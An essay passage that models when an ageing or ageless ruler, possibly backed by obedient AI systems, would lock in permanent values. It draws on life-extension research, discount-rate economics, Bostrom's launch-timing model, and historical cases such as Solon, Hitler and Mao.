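### Would ageless dictators rule much longer?

Life extension gives the ruler time to reflect only if they keep power. Anders Sandberg, who has worked on human enhancement and the long-term future, has estimated how much longer dictators would rule if they didn't age. He described the work on the 80,000 Hours podcast, and a reader quoted it in a reply to *Against immortality?* (Cotton-Barratt, 2022).

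Sandberg used databases of political leaders that record how authoritarian each one was. He fitted a Cox proportional hazards model, which estimates how much factors such as age raise or lower the risk of losing power, and used it to simulate the same leaders as if they never aged. On average, the simulated leaders stayed in power four years longer, compared with an average reign of about 12 years.

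The gain from life extension is small because ageing ends relatively few dictatorships. A new dictator has many enemies and a high risk of falling. The risk drops as they get rid of competitors, then slowly rises again, partly because of age. Most of those who fall lose power to people around them, such as generals who want the job and get tired of waiting.

In the model, these people are a separate yearly risk that medicine can't reduce. The next table combines the two risks, using the 2% risk from earlier examples and the risks of deposition that Kokkonen and Sundell's data imply for European monarchs.

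| Yearly risk of losing power | Longest wait at 72, ordinary ageing | Longest wait with a 20-year-old's death rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.9 years | about 680 years |
| 0.7% (monarchs under primogeniture) | 10 years | about 60 years |
| 2% | 8.3 years | about 23 years |
| 4% (elected monarchs) | 6.5 years | about 12 years |
| 6.3% (monarchs under agnatic seniority) | 5 years | just under 8 years |

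Sandberg's ageless dictators belong in the bottom row. An average reign of 16 years implies a yearly risk of about 6.3% that the reign will end, so on average they would have less than eight years to reflect. A ruler facing that risk would gain more from loyal protection than from a cure for ageing.

Owen Cotton-Barratt found this only somewhat reassuring, because he worries about the few dictators who would hold on for a very long time rather than the average one. If 2% of dictators could keep an iron grip on their countries for a thousand years or more, he doubts the data would be rich enough to show it. If 98% of ageless dictators ruled for 16 years on average and 2% ruled for a thousand, the average would be about 36 years, and the 2% would account for more than half of all the years spent under dictators. A reply to the essay *Forever Leaders* makes a similar point with Stalin, whose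 reign ended only when he died at 74. Another reply points out that violent death, revolution and invasion would still limit a ruler who didn't age.

Another reader, Matt Brooks, argued that life extension would also keep brilliant and decent people alive, and that they would outnumber dictators and coordinate against them. Cotton-Barratt answered that dictators would attack those people first. Whoever is right about the world today, the ruler considered here has already defeated such opposition.

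AI changes the estimate mainly by replacing the people Sandberg has in mind. In his data, ageing accounts for roughly a quarter of the yearly risk of a reign ending, since an average reign of 12 years becomes 16 without it. If AI systems run the army and the police and obey only the ruler, most of the other three-quarters goes away. Ageing then becomes the main threat, and curing it moves the ruler from the bottom of the table towards the top. The four-year gain is a fair summary for dictators who depended on generals, but it is weak evidence about a ruler who doesn't, because no such ruler has ever lived.

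Life extension could also make human rivals more dangerous. Tullock's young heir is patient only because the ruler will die first. If neither of them ages, the heir might spend centuries as second in command, and if only the ruler gets the treatment, the heir will die without reigning. Either way, the most patient successors have less reason to wait, and a ruler who relied on their patience has to rely more on AI.

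Life extension also makes the prospect of a bad successor worse. A tyrant who takes power at 50 now has perhaps thirty years, and the next ruler may undo some of the damage. An ageless tyrant could rule until overthrown. For a ruler who fears one particular rival, this lowers s and shortens the wait, which offsets part of the gain from a longer life.

Long lives might also slow down the reflection. Cotton-Barratt mentions the saying that science advances one funeral at a time. Sandberg says that attempts to test it have had mixed results, and that some revolutions have swept through a field without replacing its people. If the saying is partly true of ethics, people would take longer to change their moral views in a society where nobody aged. But the ruler would have centuries to wait, so even a reflection that took three times as long could finish within the ruler's lifetime.

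Sandberg proposes a term limit, perhaps a century in any one job, for people who hold on to their posts too long. A reply to *Forever Leaders* objects that dictators routinely ignore such rules. The ruler's AI systems could enforce one, but only if the ruler gave the order and couldn't later withdraw it.

### Accidents and failing minds

At a 20-year-old's death rate, most remaining deaths come from accidents, violence and suicide. A ruler can avoid roads and small aircraft, and can afford better guards than anyone else. Halving the remaining risk would double the limit from 680 years to about 1,360. But these deaths mostly come without warning, while the diseases of old age often give some. Life extension would therefore remove most of the deaths that give a careful ruler time to plan, and a larger share of the remaining deaths would require instructions written in advance.

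The brain is the harder problem. New organs would not protect a ruler whose mind was failing. "There's no transplant for frailty or dementia as yet," the surgeon Henry Pleass told Pattillo. Reprogramming might one day work on brain cells, since the trial in the eye already targets nerve cells, but new neurons would not restore memories or judgement stored in the old ones.

Suppose a treatment gave the 72-year-old a 20-year-old's death rate but left his brain to age normally. If his risk of dementia is 1% this year and doubles every five years, roughly as it does in old age, his limit would be just under 15 years instead of 680. That is about four years more than he would have with no treatment.

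Life extension that preserved a ruler's body but not his judgement might leave him worse off than death would. When a ruler dies, a chosen successor or trustee can take over, but a healthy ruler who has lost his judgement could stay in office for centuries, signing whatever the people around him put in front of him. The incapacity clause in his instruction would therefore matter more than it does over an ordinary lifespan.

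### Surviving as a digital mind

Uploading might solve both problems. A whole-brain emulation would not age, and Bostrom mentions uploading with periodic backup copies as a way to live vastly longer than 1,400 years. If a fire destroyed the running copy, another could start from the latest backup, losing only the days since that backup was made. Only the loss of every copy would then count as death. A ruler who wanted to live to the end of a 10,000-year reflection would need a life expectancy of more than 20,000 years, and backups are the only proposal here that could plausibly provide that.

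An emulation could also think faster. At 100 times human speed, it could do 20 years of private thinking in about ten weeks. But like faster AI advisers, it would do little to speed up social experiments or public debate.

Brain emulation is much further off than drugs that slow ageing. In 2024 researchers published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, and a wiring diagram alone doesn't show how strongly each connection acts or how it changes with experience. A ruler of 72 can't count on emulation arriving within ten years unless AI speeds up neuroscience even more than Amodei expects it to speed up medicine. The ruler would also have to be scanned before developing dementia, because an accurate copy would have it too.

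Philosophers disagree about whether an emulation would be the same person as the original or a new person with the same memories. The answer matters to a ruler who wants to go on living, but it matters much less for the timing of lock-in. In the model, that depends on whether someone will finish the reflection and act on it as the ruler would have done. An accurate copy would do so whether or not it was the ruler, like a trustee who already knew what the ruler meant. Emulation is therefore more useful to an idealist than to a selfish ruler, who may gain nothing from a copy's survival.

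A digital ruler would have new weaknesses. Anyone with access to the computers could alter the ruler's values without causing a visible injury, or start a second copy and give it different information. Two copies that had reflected separately for a year might reach different conclusions, and each would have an equal claim to rule. The ruler would need to decide beforehand which copy the AI systems should obey, and ensure that no copy, including the one in power, could change that rule.

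## What does the ruler's impatience do to the choice?

Full rejuvenation would let a 72-year-old ruler wait about 680 years in the base case, but only if they value a good future that begins in 680 years as much as one that begins today. Most people would rather have good things sooner. Economists express this preference as a yearly discount rate.

### Impatience and the risk of death

Someone who takes $100 now instead of $110 next year may be worried about dying before then, which could make the choice sensible. Or they may simply care less about next year, which is pure time preference.

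The economist Menahem Yaari showed in 1965 that not knowing when they will die can make people act as if they were impatient. In his model, a person who doesn't care about heirs plans their spending as if their yearly chance of death were added to their discount rate. If they can buy a fair annuity, which pays an income for life and nothing afterwards, this addition no longer affects how they spread their spending over time. A contingent instruction with a reliable AI trustee does much the same for the ruler, but it doesn't change the ruler's pure impatience.

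*Why wait?* (2026), a comparison of waiting problems across several fields, notes that psychologists and economists usually treat the discount rate as a preference, while biologists who study life histories derive it from death rates and population growth. The paper advises people whose discounting is psychological to reduce it, but says those who face real hazards may need policies or institutions to change the hazards.

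Many philosophers think that nobody should discount the future merely because it is later. Frank Ramsey, who worked out in 1928 how much a nation should save, called the practice "ethically indefensible". He had been more relaxed in an earlier talk, saying that the world would one day cool and everything would die, but that "its present value at compound discount is almost nothing". Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that distance in time matters no more in itself than distance in space. He pointed out that at a 5% discount rate, one death next year counts for more than a billion deaths in 500 years.

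Parfit was more tolerant of people who discount their own futures. He thought it need not be irrational for someone to care less about their self in forty years, who may share few of their present memories and aims. This might excuse a ruler for neglecting their own old age, but not for neglecting the people who will live under the values they lock in.

Economists who study climate policy mostly choose low rates of time preference. Nicholas Stern's 2006 review for the British government used 0.1%, to allow for the chance that humanity dies out, and William Nordhaus used 1.5%. When Drupp and colleagues surveyed about 200 experts in 2018, the median answer was 0.5% and the most common was zero. Bostrom treats 1.5%, 3% and 5% as low, medium and high. The 3% in the examples below is therefore high for public policy, but lower than the rates people usually show in experiments with their own money.

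### Adding a discount rate to the model

Suppose the ruler values a future that begins in T years at exp(−rT) times the value of the same future beginning today, where r is the rate of pure time preference. Deferring is then worth

exp(−rT) × [p(1 + g) + (1 − p)s],

and locking in today is still worth 1. This assumes that the years of reflection have no value themselves, and that a successor's choice takes effect only when the reflection would have ended. At 3%, a 20-year delay takes away 45% of the value of everything that follows.

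The table uses the base case (g = 0.5, s = 0.2) and constant death rates.

| Yearly rate of pure time preference | Longest wait with 13 years to live | Longest wait with 1,400 years to live |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.3 years | about 680 years |
| 0.1% | 6.2 years | about 250 years |
| 0.5% | 5.8 years | about 72 years |
| 1.5% | 5.1 years | about 26 years |
| 3% | 4.3 years | about 13 years |
| 5% | 3.5 years | about 8 years |

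Rejuvenation makes the limit on waiting more than a hundred times longer for a perfectly patient ruler, but only about three times longer for one who discounts at 3%. At that rate, even a ruler who could never die would wait no more than 13.5 years. Impatience matters less for someone with a short time to live, but by the life table a 3% rate still cuts the 72-year-old man's limit from 10.9 years to just under seven.

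The result is similar when the gain comes gradually. Suppose reflection yields 90% of its possible gain within 20 years. A patient ruler with 1,400 years to live would reflect for about 36 years and get 98% of the gain. A ruler with the same lifespan but a 3% discount rate would stop after four years with 37% of it, at the same point as the patient 72-year-old under ordinary ageing. A 3% discount rate shortens a nearly ageless ruler's reflection about as much as a 3.7% yearly chance of dying would shorten a patient ruler's. The death rate has to be higher because some of the future's value survives under a successor, whereas discounting reduces all of it.

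### Putting present views into force provisionally

In the model so far, an impatient ruler gets nothing until the reflection ends. But the ruler could enforce their present views in the meantime, under an order that expires when the reflection is over.

Suppose this provisional order is worth 90% as much, year for year, as a permanent one. For a ruler who discounts at 3%, the first 20 years hold 45% of the value of the whole future, so the provisional order is worth about 0.41 (0.9 × 0.45). If the ruler has 1,400 years to live, the period after those 20 years is worth 0.81. Deferring is worth about 1.22 in total, compared with 1 for locking in now, so the ruler should wait. The longest worthwhile wait rises from 13 years to about 57.

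For a 20-year reflection, deferring is better if the provisional order is worth more than about 41% as much as a permanent one. If the two were worth the same, the discount rate would cancel out of the comparison, and the decision would depend only on survival, the gain from reflection and the successor. Impatience therefore favours early lock-in only when the ruler loses something in the next few years by not making the order permanent.

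Temporary rules may work less well than permanent ones, because people might be less willing to build their lives around them and opponents might wait for the order to expire. Fewer people might also argue against a creed that is in force during the reflection, which would lower g. But in this example g could fall from 0.5 to about 0.1 before early lock-in became the better choice.

Provisional enactment doesn't protect against death. For a 72-year-old man with a 19% chance of surviving a 20-year reflection, it raises the value of deferring only to 0.65 at a 3% discount rate. With a perfectly reliable contingent instruction alone, deferring is worth 0.60 at that rate, down from 1.10 when he was patient. With both, deferring is worth about 1.01, so waiting is barely the better choice.

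### How far ahead does an impatient ruler look?

If each year of the future is equally good, a ruler who discounts at 3% a year places half of the future's value in the first 23 years, 95% in the first century, and about 0.25% in all the years after the second century. To this ruler, a creed that lasts a million years is worth about 5% more than one that lasts a hundred.

A consistently impatient ruler therefore has little reason to lock in the far future. A ruler with 1,400 years to live can get nearly everything they want just by entrenching their own power. A ruler with 13 years left still cares about the successor, because about two-thirds of the value comes after their death. But they care mainly about the successor's first few decades, and an ordinary constitution might last that long.

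This reassurance is weaker if the future grows in value, as it may if people settle other planets. If its value grew by 3% a year, this would cancel the discounting, and later centuries would count as much as this one. Growth could continue at that rate for a while, but over ten thousand years it would multiply the value by far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

A ruler who cares little about the far future has little reason to protect it. By this ruler's reckoning, reflecting on everything after the first century could add at most about 0.025 to the future's value. If a permanent decree made the next hundred years run 3% more smoothly, the ruler would issue it and lock in the rest of the future as a side effect. An adviser trying to prevent this would do better to offer another easy way to keep order than to talk about distant generations.

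Real rulers may also be inconsistent. A ruler may want their laws in force this year and want them to last forever. Enforcing the laws provisionally would satisfy the first wish and leave time to think about the second.

### Bostrom's model of when to launch superintelligence

Bostrom's paper on superintelligence puts death and impatience into one model, and discounting there can push the decision either way. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. His simplest case compares launching now with never launching. People alive today expect 40 more years without a launch, 1,400 after a good one and none after a disaster, so launching gives them a longer expected life if the chance of disaster, x, satisfies

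(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below 97.1%. If a successful launch added only 20 years, the cut-off would be 33.3%.

This result is about expected years of life and is not a recommendation, and discounting changes it a lot. At 3%, 1,400 expected years are worth about 33 undiscounted years and 40 are worth about 18, which lowers the cut-off from 97% to 44%. Discounting shrinks the benefit of launching more than the loss from a failed launch, because most of the benefit comes centuries from now and the lost years are close. If safety research can still reduce the risk, people who discount should wait longer for it.

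Impatience shortens the best wait, rather than lengthening it, if life after the launch is sufficiently better as well as longer, because waiting postpones the improvement. Suppose the initial risk is 50% and safety research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. If life is no better after the launch, a 3% discount rate lengthens the best wait from 9.4 years to 11.3. If life is twice as good, the same rate shortens it from 9.2 years to 6.7, according to his formula.

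The ruler's choice resembles the second case, because locking in values makes the world better by the ruler's standards from the first day. If the ruler enacts those values provisionally, life before the final decision differs less from life after it, so there is less reason to hurry.

Bostrom also considers a fall in the death rate before the launch. His example combines discounting with life becoming twice as good and some aversion to risk. In it, a system becomes ready to launch in ten years. Safety work before then removes 5% of the remaining risk a year, speeds up sharply once researchers have the finished system, and then slows again. The table gives the best length of pause after the system is ready.

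| Risk of launching today | Present death rate, 3% discount rate | Death rate falls to 1 in 1,400, 3% | Death rate falls to 1 in 1,400, 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 years | 1.5 years | 6.3 years |
| 80% | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 10.7 years |
| 95% | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 17.7 years |

At a 3% discount rate, removing most of the danger of dying lengthens these pauses by at most five years. He says this is because most of the safety gains come early and the discount rate is much larger than the new death rate. The pauses in the last column are longer partly because people who discount less would wait longer anyway. The increase at 3% can be larger in other cases. If the system were ready today and the risk were 80%, the best pause would rise from 6.3 years to 18.

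### What the ruler can't borrow from Bostrom

In Bostrom's model, people risk their own remaining years, and anyone who dies while waiting loses all the centuries they might have lived. But the ruler is deciding about a future that will mostly come after their death, so if they die early, they lose only the amount by which the successor's choice is worse than their own.

Launching superintelligence also removes the ruler's reason to hurry, because it brings medicine that stops people dying. Locking in a creed does nothing for the ruler's health. A selfish ruler might well rush to build superintelligence for the medicine. Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021) would predict this, because it finds that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept riskier gambles than humanity as a whole should, a result that worried Binder. But that ruler would still have no reason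 to lock in values.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström criticizes the paper for counting only people who are already alive, although Bostrom's earlier work helped to establish the case for caring about vast numbers of future people. He also objects that it measures well-being and mostly ignores what people want. He thinks the average person would reject even a 1% chance of being killed by AI in 2030 in exchange for a life of a thousand years. The paper also leaves out consent, which he thinks should come from a solid majority of the world's population.

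Bostrom says he is leaving out future generations for now, and that the analysis doesn't by itself support any policy. Häggström calls the restriction to existing people a kind of deniability clause, because it lets Bostrom tell critics he is only working out where one perspective leads. He thinks Bostrom should take responsibility for what he chooses to publish first. That complaint may be fair, but it doesn't make the calculations wrong. Bostrom does allow for people who would refuse to bet their present life on a much longer one, which lengthens the best waits somewhat. Leaving out future people is harder to fix. The model gives the same score to a 97% chance of killing everyone and a certainty of killing 97% of people, though the second would leave survivors.

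This omission means the paper can't be used to justify early lock-in, since nearly everyone a permanent creed would affect hasn't been born. The objection about consent also applies to the ruler, who would be deciding for everyone without asking. An impatient ruler would lose little by asking. At a 3% annual discount rate, a two-year worldwide consultation lowers the future's value to the ruler by about 6%, and by less if a provisional order is in force while people debate.

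### Why a ruler might abandon a plan to reflect

The discount rates above are constant, so they never make the ruler regret a plan. *Why wait?* notes that if the reward also grows at a constant rate, someone who starts out waiting will wait forever. Robert Strotz showed in 1955 that people whose discount rate depends on how far away a reward is will often abandon their own plans. The most familiar case is present bias, which means discounting the near future much more steeply than the distant future.

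Suppose the ruler divides the value of anything t years away by 1 + 0.1t. Today's creed is worth 1 now. A better creed, worth 1.5, would take ten years to find, so it counts as 0.75, and the ruler locks in today's creed. Twenty years before taking power, the same person would have valued enacting that creed on their first day in power at 0.33, and finding the better one ten years later at 0.375. They would have planned to reflect, and would have kept to this plan until ten years before taking power.

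Strotz saw that people who expect to change their minds in this way can bind themselves in advance. Before gaining full control, a future ruler could instruct their AI systems to refuse any permanent order for the first ten years. The instruction would need an exception in case the ruler was dying.

Present bias can also cause procrastination. Bostrom gives the example of a swimmer who means to go in but balks at the cold water. A constant discount rate would have to be about 50% a minute to explain this. Procrastination could add to the endless postponement of superintelligence that he worries about. A ruler might postpone the reflection itself, because it means admitting doubts and listening to critics now for the sake of a better decision later.

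An old ruler stands to lose a lot from such delay. The 72-year-old man has about a 12% chance of dying within four years. If he puts off starting for those four years, his expected loss is about 0.09, more than the 0.07 he would have gained by spending them in thought.

A ruler has a reason to put off choosing, since AI advisers might be better next year. Researchers face a similar question about when to pause AI development. In the model of *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), earlier months of a pause reduce risk more. A month at the start of a period of rapid progress reduces the total hazard by 0.117, but after about 16 months a further pause does more harm than good, because the existing AI is already dangerous and there is little future risk left for new knowledge to prevent. The paper acknowledges that stronger models could reverse this by making later safety research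 more productive, and cites Bostrom, who favours pausing late. Better advisers are a reason for the ruler to leave some questions for later, but thinking early would improve every provisional order given in the meantime.

### Would longer lives make rulers more patient?

The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1993 that a ruler's time horizon affects how they treat their subjects. He took the idea from the case of Feng Yuxiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s who taxed his territory heavily but kept other bandits out, and was popular for it. A roving bandit takes everything because he won't be back, while a stationary bandit takes a share each year and has a reason to keep people productive. But a stationary bandit who expects to lose power soon does better to seize what he can.

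For example, suppose a farm is worth 100 and yields 5 a year in tax. A patient ruler should confiscate it if they expect to rule for less than 20 years. A ruler who discounts the future at 3% a year should confiscate it if they expect to rule for less than about 30 years. To this impatient ruler, the tax is worth about 130 over a fifty-year reign and 167 over a reign of 1,400 years, so life extension would do little to improve their conduct if they already expected to rule for fifty years.

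Clague, Keefer, Knack and Olson tested the idea in 1996 and found that autocracies protected property and contracts better when the ruler had been in power longer. This fits the theory, but rulers who respect property may also last longer. Olson's bandit wants revenue for himself, unlike the ruler considered here. But the benefits of reflection also come later, so a ruler who expects to be gone by then has less reason to reflect.

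Studies of age and patience have found different patterns. Green, Fry and Myerson (1994) found that children discounted delayed rewards most steeply and older adults least. Read and Read (2004) found that people around 75 discounted more than younger people, and that the middle-aged were the most patient. Falk and colleagues (2018), who surveyed 80,000 people in 76 countries, also found that patience peaks in middle age. But when Seaman and colleagues (2022) combined 37 studies, they found no sizeable link between age and discounting.

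We therefore have no good reason to give a 72-year-old a different rate of time preference in the model from a 40-year-old. Individual differences matter more than age, so advisers could learn more from a ruler's past choices. Most of the experiments offer people money for themselves, so an old person who takes the smaller sum today may just be allowing for the chance of dying. These experiments are weak evidence of how long someone would wait for a better creed that other people will live under.

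## Do rulers near death in fact hurry to fix their views?

In the model, a ruler should fix their views sooner if they are old or ill, and sooner still if they distrust whoever will replace them. No leader has yet been able to lock in values permanently, but some have tried to bind later generations with oaths, purges and wars. Their actions are a rough test of whether rulers behave as the model predicts.

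### Lawgivers who went away

Around 594 BC the Athenians, divided over debt and land, gave Solon the power to rewrite their laws. Herodotus writes in *Histories* that they swore to live under the new laws for ten years, and that Solon then sailed away for ten years so that nobody could make him repeal any. Plutarch writes in *Life of Solon*, about five centuries after *Histories*, that the laws were to stay in force for a hundred years, and that each official who guarded them vowed to dedicate a golden statue at Delphi if he broke one.

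A ten-year term for Solon's laws would have been a trial period, after which the Athenians could keep what worked, while a hundred-year term would have bound people not yet born. Herodotus and Plutarch agree that Solon left Athens for ten years, and neither connects his absence with his death. He was probably in his forties and lived for about another thirty years. Plutarch says he left because citizens kept coming to him with questions and complaints, and he hoped they would get used to the laws while he was away.

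Solon's laws outlasted the peace they were supposed to bring. The old quarrels returned within four years of his departure, according to EncycloReader, and his relative Peisistratus eventually seized power as a tyrant. But Peisistratus kept most of the laws. By contrast, much of Stalin's and Mao's programmes was abandoned after their deaths, even though their regimes survived.

Lycurgus, the legendary lawgiver of Sparta, supposedly went further. According to Plutarch's *Life of Lycurgus*, he waited until his institutions had taken root in Spartan custom, then tried to make them last forever. He told the citizens that he had to consult the oracle at Delphi on one last important matter, and made the kings, the senators and the people swear to change nothing until he came back. The oracle approved the laws. Lycurgus sent its answer home and starved himself to death so that the oath would never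 expire.

In the model, death is the deadline for a decision, but Lycurgus used his death to enforce one. He was also in no hurry, since he tried out his laws and asked for a verdict on them before making them permanent. Plutarch says he was at an age when life was not yet a burden.

Plutarch claims that Sparta then kept the laws for five hundred years, and that none of its next fourteen kings changed them. But in the same *Life*, he says two kings added a clause that let them and the senate overrule the people's assembly. About 130 years after Lycurgus, Sparta gained the ephors, magistrates who limited the power of the kings. Plutarch admits that everything about Lycurgus is disputed, including when he lived. Many modern historians doubt that he existed, so the story is better evidence of what Greeks admired in a founder than of what any founder did.

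### Hitler's deadline

On 5 November 1937 Adolf Hitler, then 48, told his foreign minister, his war minister and the heads of the armed forces that Germany had to conquer land in Europe. *Summary of Hitler's Meeting with the Heads of the Armed Services* (Hossbach 1937), which his adjutant wrote five days later, records that Hitler asked them to treat what he was about to say as his "last will and testament" if he died. He wanted to act by 1943–45 at the latest, if he was still alive, and one of his reasons was "the aging of the movement and its leaders".

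On 22 August 1939, as war approached, Hitler told his generals that nobody knew how long he would live, so it was better to fight now. The next day he told the British ambassador, Nevile Henderson, that he would rather have a war at fifty than at fifty-five or sixty. According to Ian Kershaw's biography, he had long worried about his health and feared cancer, which killed his mother at 47.

Most of the argument in the memorandum, however, concerns Germany's military and economic position rather than Hitler's health. He expected that by 1943–45 other countries would have rearmed, so Germany's relative strength would be falling. Its weapons would be going out of date, and its secret ones might no longer be secret. A shortage of foreign currency could cause a food crisis in any year after that. Hitler also said he would attack Czechoslovakia earlier, perhaps in 1938, if civil strife or another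 war tied down the French army. A healthy ruler with the same beliefs would have chosen about the same deadline.

Hitler's life expectancy also gave him little reason to hurry. A German man of 48 could expect to live more than another twenty years, and his chance of dying before the deadline was about one in ten. Hitler also feared assassination, as he told his generals, but the arms race would have given him reason to hurry in any case. The historian A. J. P. Taylor argued in 1961 that the meeting was largely a manoeuvre in domestic politics, meant to win support for more rearmament. If so, Hitler may have spoken of a last testament partly to make his listeners feel the urgency. Most historians take the memorandum more seriously than Taylor did, but what a leader says about his own death to people he wants to persuade is not reliable evidence of his motives.

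At this meeting Hitler wanted enough land to last one or two generations, and said that later generations would have to deal with whatever came after, so he wasn't trying to settle the distant future. He also had no doubts that time might have resolved, so in the model his gain from reflection, g, was zero. We therefore can't learn from his haste whether the prospect of death makes a leader give up the chance to think.

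### Mao's search for a successor

Mao Zedong was 72 when he launched the Cultural Revolution in 1966, the same age as the ruler in the running example. He had worried for years that a successor would denounce him as Khrushchev had denounced Stalin. In 1964 the party's newspapers published a long attack on Khrushchev that called the training of successors a matter of life and death for the party and the country. The circular of 16 May 1966 that opened the Cultural Revolution warned that the party trusted some people like Khrushchev and was preparing them to take over.

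Mao talked openly about his own death too. In January 1965 he told the American journalist Edgar Snow that he would soon be seeing God. He said that young people might carry the revolution forward or reject it, that later generations would judge it by their own values, and that in a thousand years even Marx and Lenin might look rather ridiculous. Few dictators have come so close to describing the problem of early lock-in. Sixteen months later he launched the Cultural Revolution to try to make sure the young would carry the revolution on.

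The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton argued in *Revolutionary Immortality* (1968) that people cope with death by feeling that something they belong to will outlive them, such as a family, a faith or a nation. He thought that Mao relied on the revolution for this, feared its death even more than his own, and mobilised the young to renew it before he died. The theory explains why Mao turned to teenagers instead of the party machine he already controlled, and why the campaign attacked old customs and temples as well as officials. But Lifton was writing from abroad two years into the Cultural Revolution and had never treated or interviewed Mao. His theory also seems to fit almost any campaign by an old revolutionary.

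Rivalry explains a good deal even without mortality. Mao's Great Leap Forward had led to a famine that killed tens of millions of people. In 1962 Liu Shaoqi, his expected successor, told a conference of 7,000 officials that human error had caused more of the disaster than nature. Liu and Deng Xiaoping then ran much of the recovery, and Mao resented losing control of it. Liu was an obvious candidate to denounce Mao one day, but he was already a threat in 1966. Mao had also purged opponents well before he was old, in the party's rectification campaign of 1942 and the campaign against "rightists" in 1957. Stalin was only 58 when he began the worst of his purges in 1937.

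*Mao's Last Revolution* (2006), by Roderick MacFarquhar and Michael Schoenhals, gives most weight to ideology and traces the Cultural Revolution to Mao's alarm at what he saw as the Soviet Union's return to capitalism. That alarm began in the 1950s, when Mao was in his early sixties. Mortality seems to explain his method better than it explains his decision to act. Without any fear of death, he would probably still have removed Liu Shaoqi, but he would have had less reason to close the schools and set a generation of students against the party, because he could have expected to supervise the officials himself.

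Mao's attempts to choose a successor went badly. Liu Shaoqi, his earlier heir apparent, died in custody in 1969. That year the party named Lin Biao as Mao's successor in its constitution, and two years later Lin died in a plane crash while fleeing the country after an alleged plot. Mao died in September 1976. Within a month his last choice, Hua Guofeng, had arrested the Cultural Revolution's leading supporters, including Mao's widow. In 1981 the party formally blamed Mao for the movement, which it called the worst setback since 1949.

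Mao's haste probably made the reversal more likely. The Cultural Revolution gave the surviving officials a strong personal reason to undo his work, and Mao had purged their leader, Deng, twice during it. In the model, acting early protects a ruler's programme from the successor. But a leader who can't make the programme permanent may lower the value of the successor's future, s, by trying.

### Do older leaders start more fights?

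Hitler and Mao can't show how ageing leaders usually behave. Political scientists have studied this more systematically with data on international disputes, which are numerous but a poor proxy for lock-in. *Leader Age, Regime Type, and Violent International Relations* (Horowitz, McDermott and Stam, 2005) examined more than 100,000 pairs of states between 1875 and 2002. It found that older leaders were, on average, more likely to start militarised disputes, by threatening or using force, and more likely to escalate them.

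The overall rise in conflict risk with a leader's age seems to fit the idea that leaders with little time left try to finish their business. But in personalist regimes, where one person dominates the government, the relative risk fell as the leader aged. The increase with age was largest in regimes between democracy and autocracy. The ruler with AI most resembles a personalist dictator, so the study found the least haste in the group where the model predicts the most.

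One explanation is that a personal dictator can do what they like from the start and has no need to rush later, while an elected leader may have to wait until late in life for the chance. Another is that reckless dictators lose power young, so the ones who reach 75 would be the cautious ones, and their caution would not be evidence of how age affects rulers.

The finding about older leaders in general has the same kind of problem. Voters who expect trouble abroad may prefer an older, more experienced candidate, in which case the danger would explain both the leader's age and the conflict. Bertoli, Dafoe and Trager (2024), in *Leader age and international conflict*, dealt with this by studying very close elections between candidates with a large difference in age. Who wins such an election is almost a matter of luck, so countries that elected the older candidate and countries that elected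 the younger one should otherwise be alike.

Bertoli and colleagues found that countries where the older candidate narrowly won were much less likely to engage in military conflict. The effect was larger in well-established democracies and, in presidential systems, where the president's party also controlled the legislature. That suggests a leader's age matters more when the leader has more freedom to act. They connect the result with research showing that aggression declines through adult life, and with conquerors such as Alexander and Napoleon, who came to power young. In the Crimean War, the 23-year-old emperor Franz Josef broke with Russia against the strong advice of the 80-year-old Metternich. The rivalry that followed in the Balkans helped lead him into the First World War at 83.

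This design gives much better evidence than a correlation across all leaders. But it covers only democracies, whose leaders expect to lose office long before they die. An old leader who avoids wars might also still want to fix the country's values by other means. Even so, neither study supports the view that old people with great personal power tend to hurry. A ruler who locked in their values early would be acting more like the young conquerors.

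### Experiments with reminders of death

Psychologists have tested a related claim, that reminding people of death makes them defend their view of the world more strongly. The claim comes from terror management theory, which Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon developed in the 1980s. The theory holds that people control their fear of death by clinging to a shared view of the world that promises some kind of permanence. In an early experiment, 22 municipal judges in Arizona set bail for a woman accused of prostitution. The judges who had just answered questions about their own death set it at $455 on average, and the others set it at $50.

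If this were true of rulers, it would work against the long reflection. An ageing ruler who thought about death every day would become surer of their creed as their time to reflect ran out. In the model, g would fall with age, and the ruler would lock in earlier than the death rate alone could justify.

Hundreds of experiments seemed to confirm the theory. When Brian Burke and colleagues combined them in 2010, they found a large average effect of about 0.8 standard deviations. Later, 21 laboratories, some with help from the theory's originators, repeated one of the best-known studies, in which Americans who had written about their own death judged a critic of the United States more harshly than other participants did. In *Many Labs 4*, Klein, Cook and colleagues report an effect of 0.07 standard deviations among more than 2,000 participants, with a margin of error that includes zero. The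 originators' help made no visible difference, but FORRT's *Role of consciousness and accessibility of death-related thoughts in mortality salience effects* quotes the team's view that it couldn't properly judge whether the help mattered, because the effect did not appear under any conditions.

Defenders of the theory replied that some laboratories had tested fewer people than planned, and that the effect reappeared when they left those laboratories out. Julia Haaf and colleagues then ran the analysis many times with different rules about whom to include and different starting assumptions. Bayesian Spectacles' *A Bayesian Multiverse Analysis of Many Labs 4* reports that most versions gave evidence against the effect. *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* describes two more attempts, with 101 Norwegians and 784 Americans, that found no increase in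 patriotism after a reminder of death.

A study of 3,447 people in 22 laboratories found that writing about death does bring death to mind, most strongly straight afterwards (Rife 2025, *Registered Replication Report*). The theory had predicted that people would push such thoughts away at first and that the thoughts would return after a delay. So the failed experiments probably did make people think about death, but the thoughts had little or no effect on their opinions.

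We therefore shouldn't assume that fear of death will make an ageing ruler more dogmatic. Most of the evidence that once made this seem likely no longer holds up. The experiments can't rule it out, though, since a student writing for ten minutes is very different from a ruler receiving a diagnosis, and nobody has tested heads of state.

Kimberly Wade-Benzoni and colleagues found in *It's Only a Matter of Time* (2012) that thoughts of death made people more generous to future strangers, to whom people usually give less than to strangers today. In one experiment, participants read about either a fatal accident or a mathematician, then decided how much of a possible $1,000 prize to give to a charity. Those who read about the mathematician gave more when the charity served people now, while those who read about the accident gave more when it served people in the future. In another experiment,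 participants playing an energy executive decided how much of a scarce fuel to use and how much to leave for future people, and those prompted to think about death left more.

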